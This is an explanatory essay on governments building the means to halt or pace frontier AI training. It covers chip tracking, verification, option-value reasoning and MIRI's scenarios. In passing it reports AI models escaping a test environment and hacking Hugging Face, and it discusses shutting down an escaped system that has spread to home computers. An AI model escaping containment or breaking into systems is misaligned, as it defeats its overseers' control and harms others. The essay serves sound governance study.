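# Preparing the means to halt frontier AI development without committing to use them

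## What it means to be ready to halt frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A halt is an enforced stop to that work beyond a stated limit, and a pause is a halt that the people ordering it intend to lift. Some researchers, AI company employees and lawmakers want governments to set up the laws, institutions, monitoring and hardware needed to halt this work on demand, and to decide later whether to use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, calls this standing capacity an "off switch". Others want a halt soon and think that waiting uses up the time in which a halt could still work. Opponents of a halt would rather nobody built this capacity.

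### Why a halt would act on training

A model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, chips process huge quantities of text and other data for months, adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. During inference, chips use the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the research agenda of MIRI's governance team, uses "compute" to mean both the chips and the amount of arithmetic they do.

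The compute used in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the running time, times the share of top speed that the chips actually reach. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP if they ran for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) at 40% of that speed. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, fits into the memory of ten chips that hold 100 gigabytes each, and those ten can serve some users. In this example, training needs 10,000 times as many chips as running one copy.

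That gap is why most proposals for a halt aim at training. A hundred thousand chips draw on the order of a hundred megawatts and fill a building that is hard to hide, whereas ten fit in a cupboard. Barnett and Scher give four reasons for targeting chips: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many, they are easy to count, and few firms make them. A halt on training also need not take anything away from the people who use AI now. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini went on working as before. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, one way to enforce a pause would keep the chips in use by making companies devote all their compute to inference for outside customers.

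Training and inference are not cleanly separate. Developers also improve a finished model through post-training, which is further training that needs much less compute than the original run. And using AI systems to do AI research is inference, so thousands of copies could be working on a successor before any large training run begins. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore treat restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training as three separate capacities, and note that controls on training matter much less if a dangerous model already exists. Improvements in method, known as algorithmic progress, weaken training limits more slowly. They lower the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a limit that is strict enough this year may be too loose in three years.

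### Halting, pacing and shutting down

A halt, as meant here, binds every developer it covers, and somebody enforces it. A company pausing its own training run does not meet that definition. In the summer of 2026, as Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI paused its biggest run for a few weeks to tighten security, but its competitors carried on and no outside body could have made the pause longer. Barnett and Scher propose a larger halt, a global moratorium on dangerous development and deployment that might last decades. They expect it to come in stages, with an emergency response if one is needed, then a pause of months to years, then the long moratorium. A good deal of AI work would continue even then. For example, narrow AI systems for biology and medicine would likely remain legal, according to MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of the agenda.

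Pacing, or deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI systems, may fall well short of a stop. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, define it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. The simplest of their four options is a temporary pause. Another would require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The other two are restricting companies' automated AI research to models that finished training about nine months earlier, and capping the total risk a company may run, as judged by outside assessors.

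"Pacing" is used more loosely in public debate. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to pace the frontier, and the law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, stresses to clients that he proposed pacing and not a moratorium. In an Observer opinion piece, *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), pacing means slower release, with laboratories continuing development at full speed but testing their models longer before selling them. Under that definition a company could pace the frontier without slowing its research, so anyone who endorses pacing needs to be asked what exactly should slow down.

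Unlike a halt, an emergency shutdown, often called a kill switch, stops a particular AI system that is already running, such as one that has escaped its developer's control or one that a criminal is using for a large cyberattack. Barnett and colleagues cover it in a separate appendix because the work is so different. Responders would have to trace which machines the system occupies, keep it from spreading by tightening identity checks at cloud providers and online banks, and then cut it off. That is fairly simple if the system sits in a few data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could do it, and the last resorts they name for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid. There are months to put a halt in place, but there may be only hours to carry out an emergency shutdown. Both need some of the same preparation, mainly knowing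 where the chips are.

The last of the four is the readiness to do any of these things, and the label "off switch" has caused confusion about it. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, acknowledged the problem in testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced by openparliament.ca: "Branding is hard." He explained that building an off switch means having the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits if the political will appears, not shutting down AI. MIRI's term covers both stopping running systems and being able to impose a global moratorium, so a person can support one without the other. The vocabulary in Washington is no clearer, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, lists "so-called 'kill switches'" among the measures that might win supermajorities in Congress.

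### The parts of a prepared halt

A government that wanted to be able to halt frontier training on demand would need six things, roughly in this order.

1. It would have to know where the chips are, since nobody can inspect or switch off hardware that they cannot find. Barnett and colleagues suggest using the sales records of chip makers and distributors, regular inspections, and consolidation, which means moving AI chips into a limited number of registered data centres.

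2. It would need ways to check what the chips are doing. Barnett and Scher warn that dangerous and harmless AI work can be hard to tell apart, because both use the same infrastructure. Verification, the business of checking that another party keeps to an agreed limit, also presupposes a limit that someone can measure, such as a maximum number of FLOP for one training run.

3. Somebody must have the legal power to order the stop. Barnett and Scher list the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as possible authorities. They leave it as an open question whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so.

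4. The parties need a trigger, meaning an event, measurement or judgement that they agree in advance will start a halt or a decision about one. MIRI's summary describes one possibility, a "warning shot": an AI disaster that governments recognise as a sign of worse to come. It adds that no such warning need arrive in time. False alarms are expensive too, and Barnett and Scher pose the balance between the two errors as a research question without answering it.

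5. The order needs enforcement. Barnett and Scher picture an escalation in which cheap monitoring raises a suspicion, and costlier and more reliable checks, such as reading a data centre's logs or sending in inspectors, then settle it. All of this has to take less time than the breakout time, which is how long a party that broke the limit would need to build a prohibited system.

6. Finally there must be rules for restarting. A halt can end on a date, or when developers meet a condition. A statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published in 2025 has two conditions for lifting its proposed ban: broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap that ends once more flexible limits are in place.

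Researchers disagree about how much of this has to exist beforehand. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the order cheaper and more effective. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI expected a halt to be difficult without significant immediate effort, even if governments wanted one. In their 2025 assessment of the necessary techniques, data centre inspections needed no new technology, but chips that report their own location lacked even working prototypes. Much of the disagreement comes from scope. The US government could easily target a few American companies with known premises, while Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide halt that has to hold for years against states and firms with reasons to cheat.

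### From a six-month pause to an option

The best-known early call for a halt did little to prepare the means for one. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* urged all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

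Fortune (2023) noted at once that the letter calling for a pause did not explain how the pause would be verified. The letter also gave no measure for "more powerful than GPT-4". More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as caught in a "race to the bottom". The letter's failure is weak evidence about whether a halt can work, since nobody had built any of the means to carry one out, but it shows how little a request achieves among competitors who cannot check on one another.

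Barnett and Scher believe that the present course of AI development will probably end in human extinction, and they want a long global halt. Because they saw too little political will for one, their main request in May 2025 was that humanity "preserve the option to halt". This is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and people who think the extinction risk is small can accept it. The agenda contains about 400 research questions. The detailed design of the off switch is among those marked as most important, and Barnett and Scher admit that plans for it did not yet have a concrete goal.

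Employees of the leading AI developers took up the idea on 28 July 2026 in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week or so earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The signers do not mention the incident. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that this carries a real risk of outrunning human understanding and control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They also say that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

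The statement drew its weight from its signers, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list from *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, it held 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 were anonymous. The official page showed 1,171 a day later, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signers are still small minorities of their companies' workforces. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that puts the share at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. Mowshowitz also remarks that xAI is conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed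 the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they do not want a pause, only the possibility of one later, backed by a third party (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked for the means to slow down later, but their statement gives almost no detail about those means. Measured against the six parts above, it omits how to find chips and check their use, who would give the order and on what evidence, how they would enforce it, and when it would end. It names no partner country and leaves open whether pacing could include a full stop.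 It targets automated AI research, the activity that limits on training runs capture least well.

Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have lost signers. Nate Soares of MIRI, whose clause-by-clause critique he quotes, calls "pace" a weasel word and wanted the signers to say that society may need the "option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". The signers disagree about stopping. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, signed too but said, "I'm not in favor of stopping."

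## The case for preparing a halt without committing to use it

Carroll and McCoy disagree about stopping frontier AI development, but both could sign the statement because it was about having the means to stop. They share the argument that governments should build those means now and decide later whether to use them. Nobody knows yet whether development will have to stop. If it does, the necessary monitoring, agreements and legal powers could take years to build, and there may not be years left once the need is clear. MIRI thinks this work can start without global agreement that a halt is necessary, since hardly anyone would dispute that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wanted to.

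Malo Bourgon took the argument to a committee of Canada's House of Commons on 26 November 2025. The motion behind the committee's study warned against unnecessarily slowing technological development, and Bourgon agreed with it, according to the official transcript, the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025). He wanted people to keep self-driving cars, today's chatbots and AI tools for discovering drugs, and to stop only the race towards AI that surpasses humans at everything. When a member asked whether the worst case called for a moratorium, he replied that one party slowing down does little to keep the others from building the dangerous system, so the effort should go into agreements between countries. He conceded that "we certainly don't have the political will" for such agreements, in an answer reproduced on openparliament.ca.

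### What the Institute for Progress would prepare

Bourgon expects governments to need the halt, but Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), who offer the most detailed programme of preparation, are much less sure. Their paper for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes scientific and technological innovation, is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a response to the employees' statement. They find real evidence for only one of the statement's claims, that companies are close to automating AI research, and they cannot tell how much automation speeds up progress. Anthropic's benchmarking shows a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

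They still favour preparing, partly because of the risks and partly for political reasons. If automated research starts to do visible harm, voters will demand action, and lawmakers without a plan may adopt a crude measure. Their example is the proposed ban on new AI data centres, which would slow the research but also take away computing power that people could use to counter the harm. An opponent of heavy regulation can accept this reasoning, because an unprepared response may be worse than a prepared one.

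The Institute for Progress proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. Experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would move its chips and staff away from that research and toward bringing existing AI to customers or making further automation safer. Nothing would change below the threshold, and AI could still improve much faster above it than it does today. The Institute does not claim that AI research has reached such a threshold, and it does not want government or companies to bind themselves to the guidelines. It sees the main value in having planned for the "day after" a sudden jump in capabilities.

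They also give five criteria for anything the government does in the near term:

- It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear.
- It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
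- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

The 23 measures that follow fall into seven groups: disclosure by companies, expertise in government, guidelines for rapid capability growth, verification technology, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, a longer American lead over China, and groundwork for international cooperation. Many of them, such as better software security, would be useful even if a halt is never needed. The best-known is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. At the end of November 2026 CAISI was getting about $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI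 tipping point*, an Associated Press report. The proposed budget would roughly match what Britain already spends.

The 23 measures would provide only part of a prepared halt. They would help to find chips, check their use and agree on thresholds, but none would give an official the power to order a stop. The Institute for Progress thinks that the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce limits at home. It is more worried about enforcement abroad, because governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would have to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. It warns that without better verification, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". Preparation in this sense makes a milder measure possible, so even someone who dislikes halts has a reason to pay for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the same lesson in his newsletter,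 where he worries that the fewer options people have for dealing with self-improving AI, the worse things will go (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*).

### Different fears, overlapping preparations

People can want the means to halt frontier AI development for different reasons, which is part of their appeal. MIRI names four catastrophes to avoid: AI that pursues its own goals, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian order. It says that monitoring and restricting frontier development would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. The Institute for Progress worries about AI that strengthens attackers faster than defenders can respond, models that escape control, and a company gaining dangerous power because its private models are far ahead of everyone else's. Voters seem open to the general idea. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans,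 including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

Different fears about AI require different kinds of halt, so people agree less on the means than it first appears. For someone who fears misaligned AI, one exception could be enough for disaster, so the halt must cover every developer able to build a dangerous system, in every country, until someone knows how to make such a system safe.

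A halt on training does nothing to stop criminals from misusing models they can already run, and the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese and openly downloadable models are only about eight months behind the American frontier. To defend against AI-designed viruses, the institute proposes that the government require DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, and stockpile respirators. It argues that such resilience raises the level of capability at which pacing would become necessary. Someone whose main fear is a home-made pandemic might well fund these defenses first and leave the chip registry for later.

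A halt lowers the chance of war only if both sides find it credible, so a capacity that only Washington can inspect or operate is worth little. People who fear concentrated power are in the most awkward position, because the means of halting AI are themselves a form of power. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports "building the brakes" in case stronger evidence of danger appears. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he finds it unclear whether some kinds of restraint would make concentration of power better or worse. MIRI concedes in a footnote that coordination leaves fewer parties in control of AI. It thinks the risk of permanent authoritarian rule is relatively low if many countries build the means to halt AI together, and more severe if a halt comes after one country has won a decisive lead.

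These differences would show up in the thresholds. The Institute for Progress suggests three example thresholds: an AI that finds a cheap way to break widely used encryption, an AI that can design a biological weapon producible with equipment below a certain cost, and a series of incidents with misbehaving models that together cause more than a set amount of harm. An AI could cross any one of these thresholds without coming near the others. Coalition members that agree to count chips and inspect laboratories may still disagree about which findings should lead to action.

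### Option value

Economists worked out in the 1970s why the ability to do something later can be worth paying for. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural environments. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of land now or wait one period. Development is permanent, but undeveloped land can still be developed later. By the second period, the owner will have learned what each choice is worth.

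Suppose, with invented figures, that the development is a dam. If the owner builds it now, it earns 10 in the first period and 60 in the second. If the owner waits, the untouched valley earns nothing in the first period, and in the second it proves to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, for an average of 50. An owner who plans on averages expects to build in the second period anyway, because 60 is more than 50. Waiting therefore looks worth 60 and building now looks worth 70, so this owner builds now.

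An owner who expects to learn does a different sum. Half the time the valley proves to be worth 100, and the owner keeps it. Half the time it proves worthless, and the owner builds the dam for 60. Waiting is then worth 80 on average, which beats 70. The gain from learning, 20, is the option value. In symbols, with V for what the valley is worth in the second period, D for what the dam is worth, and E for the average over all outcomes, it is

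E[max(V, D)] − max(E[V], E[D]).

The value of an option can never be negative, because an owner who chooses after learning more does at least as well on average as one who has to choose beforehand.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a closely related result in their 1994 book on investment. In their model, a firm can sink money into a factory now or wait a period to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The chance to invest resembles a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy at a fixed price. Fisher argues that this model is formally equivalent to the one he developed with Arrow. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's measure, the value of learning for someone who has waited, from Dixit and Pindyck's, the net value of waiting. In the valley example, learning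 is worth 20, but waiting gives up 10 of early income from the dam, so the net gain is 10.

According to the OECD, the result holds only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. According to Fisher, postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting and can still act on what they learn.

Frontier AI development fits this model fairly well. Nobody can recall a published set of model weights, and MIRI's worst case, human extinction, is irreversible too. But the owner of the valley keeps the option by doing nothing, whereas a government that does nothing about AI may lose the ability to halt it, so it has to create that ability and maintain it. Also, the choice that preserves flexibility in the model is to leave the land alone, and the AI equivalent is to stop development, not to continue it while preparing the means to halt. Option value therefore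 supports preparing over doing nothing, but it favours preparing over halting now only if the irreversible step is still some way off and there will be time to see it coming.

The same economic reasoning can support the opposite side. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting* for the American Enterprise Institute, applies it to legislation. A legislature can regulate AI today or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more, and Rinehart argues that rushing risks getting the rules wrong. He points out that a large body of law already applies to AI, and says that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer who testified alongside Bourgon, gave the Canadian committee similar advice. He said that moving slowly and steadily is often wiser in law, and that members should look for gaps in existing statutes before adding requirements.

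Rinehart has a point, because policy can be irreversible too. The OECD makes the same point in general terms, and an agency with staff and a budget is hard to abolish. His argument counts against rules that bind companies now, but much less against a register of chips or a tested method of inspection, which don't commit anyone to anything. A government holding authority in reserve also needs that authority to work when it is used. If detection matters most, there is a good case for funding monitoring.

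### A rule for when to prepare

Whether the option is worth its price depends on what it costs and how much it helps. Preparing makes sense if

p × (s1 − s0) × L > C + q × M.

Here p is the chance that governments later judge a halt necessary. The chance that the halt works is s0 if they have not prepared and s1 if they have. L is the loss that a successful halt averts, minus the losses the halt itself causes. C is the cost of readiness. q is the chance that someone uses the means wrongly, and M is the damage if they do.

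The rule above comes from comparing expected losses. Without preparation, the expected loss is p × (1 − s0) × L. With preparation, it is p × (1 − s1) × L + C + q × M. Preparing is better if the second loss is smaller, and rearranging that inequality gives the rule. Because a government can order a foolish halt without any preparation, q should count only the extra chance that preparation creates.

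The figures in this example are invented. Suppose p is 5%, preparation raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and L is $10 trillion. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.20 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. If readiness costs $5 billion and there is a 1% chance of a wrongful halt that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost is $5 billion plus $10 billion, or $15 billion. The table changes one figure at a time.

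| Change to the invented figures | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $15 billion | Yes |
| Preparation adds 3 points to the chance of success | $15 billion | $15 billion | Break-even |
| Preparation adds 1 point | $5 billion | $15 billion | No |
| Chance that a halt is necessary is 0.5% | $10 billion | $15 billion | No |
| Chance of wrongful use is 10% | $100 billion | $105 billion | No |

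The case for preparing depends mainly on whether readiness raises a halt's chance of success. The $5 billion hardly matters, although it is about sixty times the yearly budget that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. Someone who is very worried about AI can still oppose a given preparation because they think it would not make a halt more likely to work.

Britain's government took roughly that view in September 2026, when it rejected a proposed legal mechanism for switching off dangerous AI. It argued that blocking models inside Britain would do little if the same systems remained available or developers built them elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's repost of a BBC report. The proposal concerned emergency shutdown, but the same reasoning applies to a halt on training in any country where few of the largest training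 runs take place. For such a country, s1 and s0 are almost equal unless its readiness helps bring about a wider agreement.

In the United States, the answer depends on the kind of halt. If Lifland and colleagues are right that Washington could order American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, s0 is already high for a domestic pause, and preparation mainly reduces the downsides of pausing. For a worldwide halt that has to last for years, s0 is close to zero, so preparation has much more room to help. But nobody can be confident that s1 would be high either, and s1 also has to include the chance that someone gives the order.

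People who fear extinction will object that $10 trillion is absurdly low for L, but raising it doesn't settle the question, because M can be raised too. If L is $1,000 trillion, preparing breaks even if it adds just 0.03 points to the chance of success. But if the worst wrongful use is a permanent world dictatorship, someone could also value M at $1,000 trillion. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit and the cost would then both be about $10 trillion. When both losses are that large, C is negligible and the rule becomes a comparison between p × (s1 − s0) and q, two small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate well.

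### Learning, delay and rivals

The rule also treats its terms as fixed, but preparing for a halt, or using one, could change them. The first difficulty is that the valley's owner learns by letting time pass, while much of what people know about the dangers of AI comes from building it. Without learning, the owner would go back to comparing averages and build the dam. Carlsmith thinks a halt should mainly provide time for alignment research on real AI systems, meaning research into making them reliably do what people want. If information came only from development, a total stop would preserve the choice but not the learning that makes the choice valuable.

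A halt would limit what researchers can learn by building bigger systems. This counts more against halting at once than against preparing to halt, because development continues while governments prepare, but it does affect what they should prepare. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a way to approve certain training runs during a pause, so that researchers can learn from bigger systems when someone can assure their safety. Approving runs takes evaluators and standards, so a halt that allows them needs more preparation than one with no exceptions. Learning by building also carries a risk, because the system that provides the decisive evidence may be the one that does irreversible harm.

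Delay also does irreversible harm. Carlsmith discusses an argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2026, based on the interests of people alive now. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen lives, everyone who dies during the delay permanently loses those extra years. A halt is then worth continuing only while each extra year lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk of dying in that year. This depends on how fast the risk from AI falls, whether it starts at 10% or 99%. Bostrom concludes that even an ideal slowdown should last a few years at most.

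About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people (0.75%) die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, he estimates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He gives more weight to future generations than Bostrom's argument does, and he criticises advocates who would support a halt at a 1% risk or would lift it only given something like a formal proof of safety.

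These costs arise only if a government uses the means to halt, so they lower L and raise M but are not an argument against having the means. They also make a mistaken halt more damaging every year it lasts, which is a reason to settle the terms of restarting beforehand. A badly designed halt can even speed up development. *We're Not Ready* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a temporary ban on large training runs that leaves developers free to improve their methods and expand their hardware. When the ban ends, they use all of these gains at once, and the international race could be more intense than before.

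Rivals can respond to the preparations themselves. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if the others do, than to the prisoner's dilemma people often describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction, against 60% if its rival gets there first. If the rival is racing, the country should race too. But if both hold back, the chance of extinction falls to 10%. If extinction counts as 0 and a world on the country's own terms counts as 1, racing alone is worth 0.5, and holding back together is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world order. The country should therefore hold back if its rival does, as long as it values a shared order at more than about 0.56.

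In a game like that, visible preparation can help before anyone uses it. A government that lets others inspect its data centres gives them reason to believe it will hold back if they do. Carlsmith cautions that a government that does not believe in the danger may race regardless, because reassurance would not change its best move. Preparation might also make things worse. A company that expects governments to be able to stop it in two years has a reason to hurry now, and a rival may see monitoring as espionage.

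Under the Institute for Progress's programme, Washington would use its AI dialogue with Beijing to develop shared guidelines and prepare verification. It would also tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, spy more on Chinese laboratories, and seek a lead that could grow from about eight months to more than two years. The programme presents these aims as compatible because a longer lead would give America more time and leverage. But a Chinese official could see an American chip registry as either a step towards an agreement or a better way of denying China chips, and the chance that a joint halt would ever work depends partly on which the official believes.

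## The case for halting soon instead of waiting with the means ready

The Institute for Progress wants governments to be ready for a slowdown they may never need. MIRI's governance team also wants readiness, but it expects governments to need a halt and would like one sooner if the politics allowed. Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies want Congress to stop the companies now and build the institutions during the pause. Neither MIRI's team nor the Sanders group trusts governments to wait for a clear sign of danger and then act in time.

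### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher describe four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries jointly build the means to monitor and restrict AI development, and later use them for a worldwide moratorium.
- US National Project: the American government takes a leading part in AI development, races to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than human experts at every mental task), and uses it to control AI development everywhere.
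- Light-Touch: companies make most of the decisions, much as they do today.
- Threat of Sabotage: great powers keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to interfere with any project that goes too far.

They rate how much risk each scenario carries of the four catastrophes that MIRI wants to avoid.

| Scenario | AI escapes human control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
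| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The National Project does badly because too many things have to go right. America would have to stay ahead, protect its models from theft, avoid a war and make superintelligence do what its builders want. MIRI adds that winning the race might not help, because the AI systems would probably end up with the power. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how the light touch could last, since governments will step in once AI matters to their armies. They also doubt that better defences can make up for the open release of powerful models, because biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

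Sabotage could work only within a narrow range of security, where laboratories are secure enough to keep models from terrorists but open enough for rival governments to see and disrupt their progress. If governments agreed to let each other inspect their laboratories, the arrangement would start to resemble an off switch.

The ratings are the judgement of Barnett and Scher, who regard loss of control as the default outcome of superintelligence. They also seem to assume that the halt holds. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the off switch, but do not raise its risk ratings to reflect that difficulty. They admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, because they leave open how development would resume.

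### How MIRI expects a halt to begin

MIRI thinks the off switch could be used before every part of it exists. The short pause that Barnett and Scher expect before the long moratorium would give time to build the rest.

Whether America could pause first depends on the size of its lead over China. If the lead is large, Washington could stop its own companies and use the time to negotiate. A pause that set America back would also show other countries that it takes the danger seriously. If the lead is small, America and China would have to stop together. MIRI thinks an international pause is probably safer and politically easier than America pausing alone.

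A disaster might start the process, but MIRI says governments might also act before one. Barnett and Scher suggest several levels of intervention that differ in length and in the activities they cover, so governments would have options between doing nothing and halting everything. The moratorium would last until researchers had robust solutions to the problems that make powerful AI dangerous, though Barnett and Scher do not claim to know all of those problems yet.

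Advocates of halting soon see one big difference between AI and dangerous technologies that were banned earlier, such as biological weapons. Those technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to businesses and armies before development must stop. If so, a government that waits will find a halt harder to accept each year.

### What it costs to wake up late

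One of the five plans that Barnett and colleagues assess, "Last-minute Wake-up", is for a world where leaders take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency first, then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips and strictly limit the compute that anyone may use for training.

A halt is harder to carry out if it starts late. People have to survive the emergency and bring it under control. Dangerous models may already exist, so governments may also have to police inference and post-training. If those models have spread, or if better methods have made dangerous AI cheap to build, the monitoring could extend to home computers. Governments would also ban research into more efficient methods. Barnett and colleagues list tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers among the tools for enforcing such a ban.

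Earlier preparation partly determines how harsh the regime must be. With good verification, governments could allow approved work to continue on chips that they might otherwise have to switch off. Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures and might not work at all, so people who dislike government intrusion have a reason to want oversight early. Nobody has run such a regime, so the comparison rests on reasoning about what it would have to cover.

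Another of their plans would stop the production of new AI chips worldwide, on the theory that the hardware needed for the most dangerous systems may not exist yet. Rival states could easily check that nobody was making advanced chips, and Barnett and colleagues think the ban might delay dangerous AI by decades. But in 2025 they expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A ban imposed after most of that growth would achieve much less.

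A prepared government would avoid some of these problems, because it would already know where the chips are and how to check them. But if it waits for substantial harm before acting, it still has to survive that harm and deal with the models that caused it.

### A bill that would halt first

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. In March he had introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Sanders introduced the new bill on 23 September and Casar the House version a day later, according to The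 Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence to include any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which the best existing models arguably already do. By the time they introduced the bill, they had narrowed the wording to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their statement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

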